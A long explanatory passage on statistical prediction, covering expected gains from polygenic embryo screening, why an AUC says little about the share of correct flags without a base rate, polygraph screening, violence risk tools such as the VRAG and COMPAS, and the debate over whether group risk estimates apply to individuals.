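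Accounting for the embryos being siblings makes a large difference for some traits. EuroFertile's *Polygenic Embryo Screening (PGT-P)* reports a 2021 analysis by Turley and colleagues in which this adjustment reduced the expected gain in schooling from 1.55 years to 0.53.

Scores for intelligence seem to hold up better. According to Aporia's *A new polygenic score for intelligence*, Herasight's score explains 16% of the variance in cognitive ability among participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and predicts differences between siblings only slightly less well. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) also reports direct genetic effects, after testing a new score on two independent groups of siblings.

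An explained variance of 16% means a correlation of .40. If siblings' IQs correlate at about .50, the standard deviation among siblings is about 10.6 points, compared with 15 in the general population. The expected gain from ten embryos is then .40 × 10.6 × 1.54, or 6.5 points. A comment on Aporia reports that Herasight's online calculator shows customers a similar gain of about 7 points for ten embryos, assuming that the chosen embryo implants.

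Independent estimates have been lower, partly because they are older. In *Embryo selection*, Gwern calculated a gain of about 3 points from ten embryos with the best score of 2016, which implies a correlation of only about .18, and put the upper limit for scores of this type at 9 points. Gwern also modelled actual IVF, using data from two groups of patients. After allowing for the number of eggs and for losses through abnormalities, freezing, failed implantation and miscarriage, the gain was only 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other. If the same share of Herasight's 7 points were lost, about 1 to 1.5 would remain. Couples with many healthy embryos would gain more.

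Even without any losses, most of the uncertainty about the child remains. Suppose a couple's children would have an average IQ of 100. The 95% prediction interval runs from about 79 to 121 for a randomly chosen embryo, and from about 87 to 126 for the embryo with the highest of ten scores. If the couple could raise both the top-scoring embryo and a random one of the other nine, the randomly picked child would have the higher IQ about 3 times in 10.

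For diseases, the benefit depends on how parents use the scores and how common the disease is. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* summarises two analyses from 2021, which found that excluding only high-risk embryos would lower the relative risk by less than 10%. Picking the lowest-risk embryo could lower it by close to 50% with some scores. If a disease affects 1% of children, halving the risk spares 5 children in 1,000. The other 995 would have been healthy anyway or would still become ill.

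Companies also combine the disease risks into one figure. Herasight says that most customers gain 1 to 4 years of healthy life, according to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, which also tests the company's index on a set of twenty embryos and gets 1.66 years for the healthiest. This is again an expected gain, and the actual gain for any one child may be larger or smaller.

Martschenko and Trejo (2026) quote Steve Hsu, a co-founder of Genomic Prediction, on the appeal of a tool that gives parents a child with "a three times higher chance of getting admitted to MIT". A gain of 6.5 IQ points can triple the chance of a rare outcome. For the couple above, choosing the best of ten embryos would raise the chance of an IQ over 120 from about 3% to 9%, so in about 91 of 100 such families the chosen child would still not exceed 120.

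## From an AUC to a decision about one case

Suppose a parole board uses a risk tool with an AUC of .70, and the tool flags a prisoner as high-risk. The board wants to know how likely he is to reoffend. The AUC only describes how often a reoffender outscores a non-reoffender, but the board is judging one person. With an AUC of .70, the share of flagged people who reoffend could be 2% or 70%, depending on the threshold and the base rate, which the AUC does not include.

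### Why the threshold and the base rate drop out

Once a tool has a threshold, two rates describe its errors. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool flags, and *specificity* is the share of people without the outcome whom it does not flag. In the earlier example, five people leave prison with scores of 8, 6, 5, 3 and 2, and those with 8 and 5 reoffend. With the threshold at 4, the tool flags both reoffenders (a sensitivity of 100%) and leaves two of the three others unflagged (a specificity of 67%). With the threshold at 7, sensitivity falls to 50% and specificity rises to 100%.

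The curve in "area under the curve" plots these pairs for every possible threshold, with sensitivity on the vertical axis and the false positive rate (100% minus specificity) on the horizontal axis. Because the area covers all thresholds, it doesn't depend on which one the parole board uses.

The base rate doesn't affect the AUC because sensitivity is calculated only from people with the outcome and specificity only from people without it. Suppose there were 30 non-reoffenders instead of three, ten each with scores of 6, 3 and 2. The AUC would still be .83, and sensitivity and specificity at a threshold of 4 would not change. But the tool would flag twelve people, ten of whom don't reoffend, so the positive predictive value would fall from 67% to 17%.

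The tool with the higher AUC can be the worse choice for a particular decision. *Forks Over Knives* warns that comparing AUCs can mislead when the two ROC curves cross. Van Calster (2020) gives an example where model B has the higher AUC. At a risk threshold of 20%, model B detects 97.0% of people with the outcome and model A detects 96.7%. But model A correctly places 26.4% of people without the outcome below the threshold, compared with 19.1% for model B. A doctor who acts at a risk of 20% considers one missed case as bad as four false alarms, and by that standard model A is better.

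### From an AUC to the share of correct flags

If a study reports only an AUC, one can still estimate the positive predictive value by assuming a shape for the scores. The usual assumption is that scores follow a bell curve both among people with the outcome and among people without it, with the same standard deviation, and that the two averages lie *d* standard deviations apart. The difference between a random score from one group and a random score from the other then has a mean of *d* and a standard deviation of √2. The AUC is the chance that this difference is positive:

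$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point *x* standard deviations above the mean. An AUC of .70 corresponds to a *d* of 0.74. At that distance, the two groups overlap so much that 23% of people with the outcome score below the average person without it.

A threshold with 80% specificity lies 0.84 standard deviations above the average score of people without the outcome and 0.10 above the average of people with it. Among people with the outcome, 46% score above the threshold.

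If the base rate is 10%, 100 out of 1,000 people have the outcome, and the tool flags 46 of them. It also flags 20% of the other 900, or 180 people. So 46 of the 226 flagged people, about 20%, have the outcome.

An AUC of .90 corresponds to a *d* of 1.81. At the same specificity, a tool with this AUC detects 83 of the 100 people with the outcome but also flags 180 people without it, so its positive predictive value is only 32%. Even a tool that detected all 100 would reach only 36%, because it would still flag the other 180.

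The table shows the positive predictive value at other base rates, with specificity still at 80%.

| Base rate | AUC of .70 | AUC of .90 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 81% |
| 30% | 50% | 64% |
| 10% | 20% | 32% |
| 3% | 7% | 11% |
| 1% | 2% | 4% |

The base rate matters more here than the quality of the tool. At a base rate of 30%, a tool with an AUC of .70 is right about a larger share of the people it flags than a tool with an AUC of .90 is at a base rate of 10%.

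Raising the threshold helps, but at a price. With an AUC of .70 and a base rate of 10%, these are the results per 1,000 people:

| Specificity | People flagged | Of these, people with the outcome | Positive predictive value | People with the outcome missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 527 | 77 | 15% | 23 |
| 80% | 226 | 46 | 20% | 54 |
| 95% | 63 | 18 | 29% | 82 |

The *likelihood ratio*, which is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, gives the same figures with less arithmetic. Multiplying the odds of the outcome before a flag by this ratio gives the odds after it. In the example with an AUC of .70 and a specificity of 80%, the ratio is 46/20, or 2.3. A base rate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying by 2.3 gives odds of about 1 to 4, the same 20% probability as before.

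In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen (2026) applies this to American defendants awaiting trial. Courts use risk tools on more than a million of them a year. In most places, between 2% and 5% of those released are arrested for a violent felony before their trial. For a flag to be right half the time at a base rate of 3%, the likelihood ratio has to be at least 32. Pollanen puts the ratio for existing tools at between 2 and 6, so at that base rate between 6% and 16% of flagged defendants would be arrested for a violent felony.

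In theory, a court could reach a ratio of 32 with an ordinary tool by raising the threshold. Under the bell-curve assumption, a tool with an AUC of .70 would then detect about 2 of every 100,000 defendants who go on to be violent.

Pollanen chose the 50% mark by analogy with the civil standard of proof, "more likely than not". American law sets no such figure for detention, and a court might reasonably order supervision, or even detention, at a lower risk. But it is misleading to describe someone as at "high risk of violence" when at least 84 out of 100 people given that label would not be arrested for violence.

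The likelihood ratio can also differ between groups of defendants. Many tools add up past arrests, charges and missed court dates. Where police patrol more heavily, people who would never commit a violent offence are arrested more often, so the tools flag more of them by mistake. Pollanen proves in a simplified model that a flag is then less reliable for the heavily policed group, even if both groups commit violence equally often. Pollanen assumes that the records of people who do become violent look the same in both groups. If heavier policing lengthens their records too, the gap in reliability is smaller.

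### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Low base rates are a particular problem for screening, where an organisation tests everyone to find a few. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examined whether the US Department of Energy should use lie detectors to look for spies in its laboratories. In its hypothetical example, 10 of 10,000 employees are spies, and the polygraph has an "accuracy index", which is an AUC, of 0.90.

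| Threshold | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail | Share of failures who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (detects most spies) | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Strict (limits false alarms) | 2 | 8 | 39 | 4.9% |

An employee who fails the lenient test is five times as likely to be a spy as an employee picked at random, but that only raises the chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200. With the strict threshold, the test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but someone who declared everybody loyal without testing them would be right 99.9% of the time.

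These figures are probably too favourable to the polygraph. The National Research Council found a median accuracy index of 0.86 in laboratory studies, and it judged that real screening is almost certainly less accurate than such studies suggest. Under the bell-curve model, a test with an index of 0.86 that detects 8 of the 10 spies also fails roughly 2,500 loyal employees. The studies also mostly involved mock crimes and people with no training in beating the test, whereas a real spy might well have been trained.

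Doctors also often screen with imperfect tests, but they usually have a more accurate test for people who screen positive. The Council knew of no such test for spies. Suppose investigators had a second test that was as accurate as the imagined polygraph and made its mistakes independently. If they gave it to the 1,606 employees who failed the lenient test, about 262 would fail both, including 6 spies. Repeating the polygraph would probably help less, because someone who is anxious about being tested is likely to be anxious again. The Council concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate for the department to rely on when screening employees, and that a failed test should at most lead to a detailed investigation.

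### Tools that predict violence

The spies are hypothetical, but psychiatrists and prison staff have assessed many real people for risk of violence. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) combined 73 samples from 13 countries, covering about 24,800 people. The publications for 43 of the samples did not include the counts of correct and incorrect classifications, so Fazel's team had to get them from the original researchers.

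The tools for predicting violence had a median AUC of .72. In the median sample, 41% of the people they flagged went on to commit a violent offence, while 91% of those they did not flag committed none. The share of flagged people who offended was 23% for tools that predict sexual offences and 52% for tools that predict crime in general. Fazel and colleagues concluded that the tools identify low-risk people quite accurately but that courts should not base detention, sentencing or release on them alone.

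This difference between high and low risk owes a lot to the threshold. Many of the tools sort people into low, moderate and high risk, and in their main analysis Fazel and colleagues counted both moderate and high as flagged. That gave a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of only 36%. At the median base rate of 32%, this is what happens to 1,000 people:

| | Violent later | Not violent later | Total |
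|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (moderate or high) | 294 | 435 | 729 |
| Not flagged (low) | 26 | 245 | 271 |
| Total | 320 | 680 | 1,000 |

The tool flags nearly three-quarters of the people. A group that large cannot differ much from the whole, and its rate of violence is 40%, compared with 32% overall. The other 271 people have the lowest scores, and only about 10% of them become violent. The base rate also makes the 91% look better than it is, because calling everybody harmless would be right 68% of the time.

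A stricter threshold would reverse the pattern. With an AUC of .72, a specificity of 90% and the same base rate of 32%, the bell-curve model gives a positive predictive value of 60%. Of the people not flagged, 74% would stay non-violent, only slightly more than the 68% of people overall. The tool would also miss about two-thirds of those who become violent. A hospital deciding whom it can safely discharge should therefore prefer the lenient threshold, while a court that needs good grounds for detaining someone should use the strict one.

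### What has changed since 2012

In *The key role of base rates*, Weber, Schnyder and colleagues (2025) reviewed 102 studies of four widely used tools and found median AUCs between .68 and .71. Their main addition is to work out how often a flag is correct at the reoffending rates that various countries now report. Only 24 of the studies contained enough information for this calculation.

| Tool | Outcome | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct flags at the lowest base rate | Correct flags at the highest base rate |
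|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of Service Inventory-Revised | Any offence | 64% | 57% | 36% (base rate 27%) | 63% (53%) |
| Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) | Violence | 62% | 70% | 23% (13%) | 35% (21%) |
| Ontario Domestic Assault Risk Assessment | Violence against a partner | 82% | 61% | 24% (13%) | 64% (46%) |
| Static-99R | Sexual offence | 46% | 86% | 6% (2%) | 33% (13%) |

Someone the Static-99R flags can thus have a 6% or a 33% risk of reoffending, even though the questions, threshold and AUC are the same. Reoffending has declined in many countries in recent decades, and as it declines, a larger share of flags are wrong.

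The table also lets us check the bell-curve model. With an AUC of .70 and the specificities above, the model's sensitivities are off by 3 points (for the VRAG) to 13 points (for the domestic assault tool). The model is therefore a reasonable stopgap when researchers publish only an AUC, but it can't replace the actual counts.

New versions of the tools have not raised the AUC either. *A Systematic Review of the Predictive Validity of the VRAG-R* (Au, Naeem and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 studies of the revised VRAG, with 3,932 people. The AUC for violence was .72, the same as the average for the original. The review rated all 15 studies as having a high risk of bias, and only two reported a test of calibration. The two studies of violence by patients inside hospitals did not find that the tool predicted it.

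Machine learning has produced some much higher AUCs. Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning for violence prediction*, found 40 models with AUCs from .68 to .99. But half of the models had fewer than ten violent people in the data for every variable they used, and guidelines recommend more than twenty for such methods. With so little data, a model can fit quirks of its own sample and then do much worse on new people. Only three of the 38 studies tested a model on data from elsewhere, so an AUC of .99 is weak evidence that anyone can predict violence that well.

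Despite these limits, judges and doctors may still do better with the tools than without them. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* analyses 31 studies that compared the two directly, covering 45,673 judgments of risk, and finds that the tools predicted offending significantly better. A parole board has to decide in any case, and a flag that is right 35% of the time may still improve on the board's own impression, as long as the board knows how often the flag is right.

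### "Good" and "excellent" AUCs

Many researchers attach a word to an AUC instead of working out what it implies for a decision, and the words vary widely. An AUC of .72 is "high" by the standard of the VRAG's developers but only "acceptable" to Au and colleagues. *Best serum biomarker combination for ovarian cancer classification* labels everything from .7 to .9 "excellent". *Logging-data-driven lithology identification of conglomerate reservoir*, a study of identifying rock types, labels the same range "moderate". In *Identifying the Oxidative Stress-related Hub Genes in Dilated Cardiomyopathy by Bioinformatics Analysis*, .72 would be "satisfactory" and .85 "outstanding".

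Expressing the same result in another unit can also change its label. *Predictive accuracy of the Violence Risk Assessment Checklist for Youth* points out that an AUC of .714, "acceptable" on a common scale, is equivalent to a difference of 0.8 standard deviations between violent and non-violent young people, which is "large" by the convention mentioned earlier.

Kozhevnikova and colleagues refused to use such bands at all, because researchers choose them after seeing their results and can make their findings look better than they are. Such labels also ignore the base rate. On the scale that makes .714 acceptable, the imagined polygraph's 0.90 is "excellent", yet 199 of every 200 employees who fail its lenient version are loyal. (An AUC also depends on who is in the sample, and pooling very different groups can inflate it.)

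Fazel and colleagues note that the violence tools' AUCs are similar to those of well-known models for heart disease. A doctor who overestimates a patient's risk of a heart attack may prescribe an unnecessary pill, while a court that overestimates a person's risk of violence may keep them locked up for years. If the court underestimates the risk, the person it releases may kill someone. Whether an AUC of .72 is good enough depends on how one weighs these harms.

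### Good ranking with wrong probabilities

Dividing every probability by 100 leaves the AUC unchanged, as explained earlier. Moving a tool to a new place can also make its probabilities wrong without changing its AUC. In the VRAG's development sample, 31% of people reoffended violently. With that base rate and the sensitivity and specificity that Weber and colleagues calculated, 48% of the people whom the VRAG flags would reoffend. In Austria, where the base rate is 13%, only 23% would. If the tool works equally well in both places, its AUC is identical, and a researcher who checked only the AUC would not notice that the stated risk was about twice the real one.

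This is easy to correct with the local base rate. The odds of reoffending are .31/.69 in the original sample and .13/.87 in Austria, so the Austrian odds are one-third as high. Dividing the odds for flagged people by three lowers their estimated probability of reoffending from 48% to 23%. This assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both places, which only local data can confirm.

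Such a correction calibrates the probabilities but does not make the tool better at telling people apart. Pollanen proves that rescaling the scores cannot change the likelihood ratio of a flag, as long as people stay in the same order and the threshold moves with the scores. The Austrian parole board would learn that a flag means a 23% probability, and could get a higher figure only with a stricter threshold or better information about the prisoners.

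Weber and colleagues recommend that experts report mainly a percentile (for example, that a prisoner scores higher than 90% of comparable offenders) and treat expected rates of reoffending with caution. A percentile does not go out of date when crime falls. But a judge who hears only "the 90th percentile" may well think the risk is near 90%, and Weber and colleagues cite evidence that judges overestimate risk even when they are given the rates. They also want experts to explain the positive predictive value, and the percentile is much less likely to mislead when that figure accompanies it.

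### When ranking is enough

Some decisions require a ranking but not probabilities. Suppose a probation service has 50 places in a supervision programme and 1,000 people who could take part, 100 of whom will reoffend without it. If everyone at risk would benefit equally, the service should take the 50 people with the highest scores. It would choose the same people even if every probability were ten times too high. With an AUC of .70, under the bell-curve model, about 15 of those 50 would reoffend without the programme, compared with 5 if the service chose by lottery.

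Even here, the AUC is an imperfect measure, because it reflects how well a tool ranks everybody, including people who have no chance of getting a place. Imagine ten people, two of whom will reoffend, and a programme with two places. Tool A ranks the reoffenders first and eighth, and tool B ranks them third and fourth. Tool B has the higher AUC (.75 against .63), but it would give both places to people who would not have reoffended, while tool A would give one to a person who would have.

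*Qualitätsmaße binärer Klassifikationen im Bereich kriminalprognostischer Instrumente der vierten Generation* (2018), a German study of tools that predict reoffending, finds that the AUC can differ unacceptably from the share of correct choices among the *k* people ranked highest. It describes that share as closer to how judges decide. A service with a known number of places should ask for that share.

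Changing the number of places changes the threshold, and with it the meaning of "high risk". The tools in *Prediction of reoffending risk in men convicted of sexual offences* give probabilities instead of fixed categories, so that users can set the threshold according to the supervision available. A probation officer might tolerate a higher risk in someone under close supervision than in someone who is unsupervised.

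A judge deciding on bail needs a probability of violence that she can compare with the level of risk the law allows. A ranking isn't enough, because she doesn't have to detain a fixed number of people. The highest-scoring of three defendants may have a 4% risk of violence, and being the riskiest of the three is no reason to detain him. However, forensic psychologists and statisticians disagree about whether a probability derived from other people can apply to an individual.

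## Whether a risk score says anything about this person

In 2007, the forensic psychologists Hart, Michie and Cooke published a calculation that seemed to rule out using risk tools to judge individuals. Their paper, *Precision of actuarial risk assessment instruments*, examined the VRAG and the Static-99, an earlier version of the Static-99R. Both tools sort offenders into categories by score and estimate an offender's risk as the share of people in his category who reoffended in earlier studies. Hart's team calculated a margin of error for each category and a much wider one for each person in it, and called the individual results "virtually meaningless". Statisticians soon objected, but the paper became influential, with 323 citations listed in Scopus.

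### Putting one person into a formula for groups

Suppose 52 of 100 offenders in a score category reoffend. Another hundred with the same scores would probably give a slightly different count, so researchers report a *95% confidence interval*, a range from a method that captures the true rate in 95% of samples. Hart's team used a formula that Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

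Here $\hat p$ is the observed proportion (.52), *n* is the number of people, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *n* = 100, the interval runs from about 42% to 62%.

To get a margin for one person, Hart's team kept the observed proportion and set *n* to 1. The formula then gives

$$\frac{.52 + 1.92 \pm 1.96\sqrt{.2496 + .9604}}{4.84} = \frac{2.44 \pm 2.16}{4.84}$$

or about 6% to 95%. The results for five of the VRAG's nine categories look similar:

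| Category | People | Reoffended violently | Interval for the group | Interval for one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0% | 0–26% | 0–79% |
| 3 | 101 | 12% | 7–20% | 0–84% |
| 5 | 116 | 35% | 27–44% | 3–91% |
| 7 | 74 | 55% | 44–66% | 7–96% |
| 9 | 9 | 100% | 70–100% | 21–100% |

The last column hardly depends on the evidence. Nobody in the lowest category reoffended and everybody in the highest did, yet the two individual intervals overlap from 21% to 79%. If researchers had followed a million people in each category and found the same proportions, the last column would not change, because *n* would still be 1.

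### The replies

Mossman and Sellke (2007) objected in a letter to the journal, *Avoiding errors about 'margins of error'*, that with 1 in place of *n*, "the formulae just don't mean anything". The 52% comes from 100 people, so *n* is 100. A sample of one person can only have a reoffending rate of 0% or 100%.

The formula doesn't work for a sample of one, even when the result entered is one that a single person could produce. If the person does not reoffend, the interval is 0 to 79%, and if he does, it is 21 to 100%. If the true rate is 20%, the interval misses it whenever the person reoffends, so this "95%" interval contains the true rate only 80% of the time. Imrey and Dawid (2015) give this example in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, the most thorough statistical critique of the calculation. They add that the formula estimates the rate of a group, and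 that changing *n* cannot make it estimate something else.

Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007), in *Authors' reply*, accepted "some of the charges" against them. They blamed the tools' developers for using statistical methods that left no proper way to calculate margins of error for individuals. But they stood by their conclusion, arguing that if the margins were not large, they were unknown or incalculable, and that courts should not accept a test with unknown margins either.

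The VRAG's developers answered that somebody still has to decide whether to release a patient. Harris, Rice and Quinsey (2008), in *Shall evidence-based risk assessment be abandoned?*, argued that these decisions would be less accurate without the tools, which would harm future victims, offenders who stay locked up needlessly, or both. They cited more than 40 evaluations of the VRAG and a related tool, covering about 8,000 people in seven countries. Hart's team replied that in a well-known review, statistical methods had beaten clinical judgement in only about 45% of studies. That figure counts every tie as a failure for the statistical methods, and the comparison of 45,673 risk judgements described earlier also favours the tools. The developers have an obvious interest in the VRAG's reputation, but their argument doesn't depend on it.

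Hanson and Howard (2010) conceded that an interval for one person will usually run from 0 to 1, but they denied that this matters. A person either reoffends (1) or doesn't (0). If his risk is anywhere between 5% and 95%, a range that covers his outcome with 95% certainty has to include both 0 and 1. A test that divided offenders into a group with a 94% risk and a group with a 6% risk would be far better than any existing tool, but the range for every offender would still be 0 to 1. A psychologist who rates someone "high risk" without a tool has the same problem, unless nearly everyone with that rating reoffends.

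### The second attempt

Hart and Cooke tried again in 2013 with *logistic regression*, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. It fits a straight line to the logarithm of the odds:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots$$

Here *p* is the probability of reoffending, the *x*'s are an offender's scores, and the *b*'s are weights the method estimates from the data. Hart and Cooke used four scores for each of 90 Canadian sex offenders, 16 of whom were investigated for, charged with or convicted of another sexual offence within about four years. The interval for each man's estimated risk was very wide, and even the intervals of men in the high-risk and low-risk groups overlapped almost completely, apart from a handful of cases. Hart and Cooke concluded that such tools cannot estimate an individual's probability of violence with reasonable precision.

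This time the method was legitimate, but Imrey and Dawid show that Hart and Cooke misinterpreted the intervals. Hart and Cooke's published code computes each interval as a margin of error for the *average* risk of everyone with the same scores. This margin shrinks as the sample grows, and it was wide here because 16 reoffenders are far too few to estimate four weights.

Harris, Lowenkamp and Hilton (2015) tested this in *Evidence for Risk Estimate Precision*, using another tool and up to 26,642 offenders, and found that the estimates become precise in large enough samples. Such margins shrink roughly with the square root of the sample size, so they should be about 17 times narrower with 26,642 people than with 90.

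By then some psychologists had accepted the argument. Mossman (2015), in *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities*, published in the *Journal of the American Academy of Psychiatry and the Law*, quotes two who advised colleagues not to report individual estimates. To show what is wrong with this advice, Mossman turns the VRAG's data into a game. Two sisters inherit nine jars of pennies, some minted in Denver and the rest in Philadelphia. Their cousin draws one penny at a time and tells them which jar it came from, and they trade tickets that pay $1 if the penny is from Denver. After 618 draws, they have seen 19 Denver pennies in 111 draws from jar 4 and 41 in 74 draws from jar 7.

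On these figures, a ticket is worth about 17 cents for jar 4 and 55 cents for jar 7. A sister who can buy a ticket on jar 7 for 17 cents should buy it, although she doesn't know which kind of penny will come out. If Hart's argument were right, she would have no reason to prefer one jar to the other.

The game shows that group data can guide a decision about a single case. But the sisters know nothing about a penny except its jar, while a psychologist who assesses a prisoner usually knows much more about him than his score. Correcting the statistical error therefore can't settle the dispute, which mixed up three questions: how precisely researchers know a group's rate, whether a particular person belongs in that group, and whether he has a true probability of his own.

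### How precisely researchers know the group's rate

Hart's critics are right that the tools are not inherently imprecise. If 13% of 100,000 offenders with a certain score reoffended, the 95% confidence interval for the group's rate would be 12.8% to 13.2%. But some of the actual samples were small, as Hart's team points out, and the VRAG's highest category contained nine people.

Even the existing data support narrower intervals than Hart's team calculated. Hart's team treated each category separately and concluded from the overlapping intervals that the VRAG's nine categories amount to only three distinct levels of risk, and the Static-99's seven to only two. Imrey and Dawid fitted one smooth curve through all the categories, so each estimate also uses data from neighbouring categories. This narrowed the interval for the VRAG's seventh category from 44–66% to 53–67%, and the same overlap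 test then gave five distinct levels on the VRAG and four on the Static-99.

These intervals are right only if risk follows the curve. In the highest category, the curve gives an interval of 76% to 89%, although all nine people reoffended. That result is consistent with the interval, since all nine would reoffend about a quarter of the time if the true rate were 85%.

A decision can also be reasonable when the interval is wide. Suppose a law allows confinement when the risk is above 50%, and a man's category has an estimated rate of 55%, with an interval of 44% to 66%. The true rate may be below 50%, but it is more likely to be above. Mossman and Sellke therefore consider it sensible to go by the best estimate. A legislature could require stronger evidence before confining anyone, for example that the whole interval lie above 50%. That would be a decision about who should bear the consequences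 of uncertainty, and the estimate would still be useful.

### Whether the person belongs in that group

Every person belongs to many groups, and the rate of an outcome differs between them. Statisticians call the problem of choosing which group's rate to use the *reference class problem*. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) gives the example of Karl, a student about to take a statistics exam. His risk of failing could be estimated from his results in other subjects or from other students' results in statistics. If Karl fails 10% of his other exams and 40% of students fail statistics, the two estimates are far apart, and neither uses all the available information.

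Comparing a person with increasingly similar people makes a risk estimate more specific to him, but Dawid finds little evidence that the rate would settle on a stable value before the matches run out. To estimate the risk that a man called Sam will die within a year, one could look at the death rate among men of his age who smoke as much as he does, then among those who also drink and exercise as much. Each added detail reduces the number of matches, until only Sam is left.

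The choice of comparison sample can decide a case. In some American states, courts can detain a sex offender after his sentence if he is likely to reoffend. *Problems with the Static-99R* (2012) reports that evaluators in such cases tend to compare the offender with a sample of men officials had already singled out as having high risk and needs. Where the law requires reoffending to be more likely than not, only the highest scores in that sample give estimates close to that threshold.

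A confidence interval can be narrow even when the group is badly chosen. Hanson and Howard imagine a bin of coins from two machines, one making coins that land heads 60% of the time and the other making coins that land heads 40% of the time. If a tester who doesn't know this flips 10,000 coins from the bin, the share of heads will be close to 50%, with a margin of error of about one percentage point, even though no coin in the bin has a 50% chance of heads. The right estimate for the next flip is still 50%, unless the person making it can see which machine made the coin.

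Hart and his co-authors had good reason to raise this problem, and they quoted Grove and Meehl, two leading advocates of statistical prediction, who call the reference class "a real problem, not a fallacious objection". Mossman agrees that reoffending rates for the same score differ between places, and questions applying a developer's rates to everyone. But the problem affects all forms of judgement. A psychiatrist who relies on experience is also comparing the patient with earlier patients, usually without stating which ones.

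Researchers still disagree about when professionals should adjust a tool's estimate to fit the individual case. Hart and Cooke want professionals to consider all the circumstances of a case. Mossman accepts that other factors can matter, but says anyone who adjusts an estimate has to show that such adjustments make estimates more accurate. Few people would insist on the VRAG's estimate for a man who has since become physically incapable of violence, but it is much harder to know how far to adjust for a new job or a supportive girlfriend.

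Dawid suggests first deciding what information a risk estimate may use. A law could list the permitted characteristics, and statisticians could then check whether the estimates match the observed rates among people who share them. The estimates would be less specific than they could be, but more likely to be right on average. An offender could still argue on appeal that the list left out something important about him.

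### Whether one person has a probability of his own

If 60% of the people in a category reoffend, everyone in the category may have had a 60% risk, or 60% may have been certain to reoffend and the other 40% certain not to. Imrey and Dawid show that researchers cannot tell these two possibilities apart by observing each person once. If researchers pick two people at random, the chance in either case is 36% (.6 × .6) that both reoffend, 48% that exactly one does, and 16% that neither does.

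The same is true for samples of any size. Let *R* be a person's own risk and *p* the group's rate, which is the average of *R*. The variance of the outcomes then has two parts:

$$p(1-p) = \text{average of } R(1-R) + \text{variance of } R$$

The average of *R*(1 − *R*) measures how much chance affects each person's outcome, and the variance of *R* measures how much people's risks differ. The two add up to *p*(1 − *p*), which is .24 when *p* = .60. All of it is chance if everyone has a 60% risk, and all of it is differences between people if 60% are certain to have the outcome and the rest are certain not to. Observing each person once gives the total but doesn't show how it divides between chance and differences between people.

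Repeated observation can distinguish fixed fates from a risk that everyone shares. Suppose researchers observed each person in five comparable periods. If fates were fixed, everyone would have the same result all five times. If everyone had a 60% risk each time, only about 9% of people would. Doctors can estimate a patient's own risk of migraines or epileptic seizures this way because these recur. But nobody can release the same prisoner five times under the same conditions.

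Imrey and Dawid therefore distinguish *individual* risk, which would be unique to a person, from *individualized* risk, which is the rate among people who share certain characteristics with him. Risk tools provide only individualized risk. Hart's team was right that the tools cannot measure individual risk, but wrong to express this as a wide interval, since the data contain no information about individual risk from which to calculate any interval. Rejecting the tools because they cannot measure individual risk would also mean rejecting every other method of assessing risk, including the clinical judgement that would replace the tools.

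Hart's team also argued that a probability between 0 and 1 makes no sense for an individual, who, unlike a group, either will or will not commit violence. Dawid agrees up to a point, writing of objective individual risks that "there are no such things!", but he doesn't conclude that estimates for individuals are meaningless. In his view, a probability is always relative to some information, even if the future is already fixed. When a good weather forecaster gives a 40% chance of rain on many different days, it rains on about 40% of them. Someone with perfect information would have said 100% for those days and 0% for the rest, but the forecaster wasn't wrong, given the more limited information they had.

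Other theories of probability allow a person or a coin to have an objective chance of its own, and philosophers have not settled whether such chances exist. A parole board can meanwhile act on the probability that its information supports, as long as it doesn't mistake that probability for a hidden property of the prisoner.

Whether a state should lock people up because of a risk score is a moral question. Mossman defends the mathematics but agrees with readers who object to using the principles of rational betting to justify confining people.

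### How the law puts it

Eric Loomis, whose sentencing the introduction described, had pleaded guilty to fleeing from a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors also believed he had driven the car in a shooting, which he denied. COMPAS rated him high-risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five under supervision. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's opinion, the report the judge received included a warning that COMPAS compares an offender with a similar group and does not predict "the specific likelihood" that he will reoffend.

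Loomis argued that a sentence should depend on his own conduct and character and not on group data. The state's Supreme Court rejected the appeal, but it ordered that judges who receive COMPAS scores must also receive these warnings:

- The developer treats the method as a trade secret and does not reveal how it weighs the factors.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet checked its accuracy for Wisconsin's population.
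- Some studies have raised the question of whether it disproportionately classifies minority offenders as high-risk.
- Users have to monitor and readjust such tools constantly as populations change.
- As mentioned in the introduction, the scores can identify high-risk groups but not high-risk individuals.

Judges may not use risk scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and a score may not be the deciding factor in judging whether that person can live safely under supervision. Judges must also give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the score.

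The warnings about the national sample and changing populations are sound, because they concern the reference class. The warning about individuals is correct if "identify" means picking out the people who will actually reoffend, but a judge could also take it to mean that a group's rate has no bearing on its members. Route Fifty makes that mistake when it claims that algorithms like COMPAS "cannot make predictions about individual defendants". The judge most needs to know how many people with the defendant's score go on to reoffend, and she can't learn that from any of the warnings.

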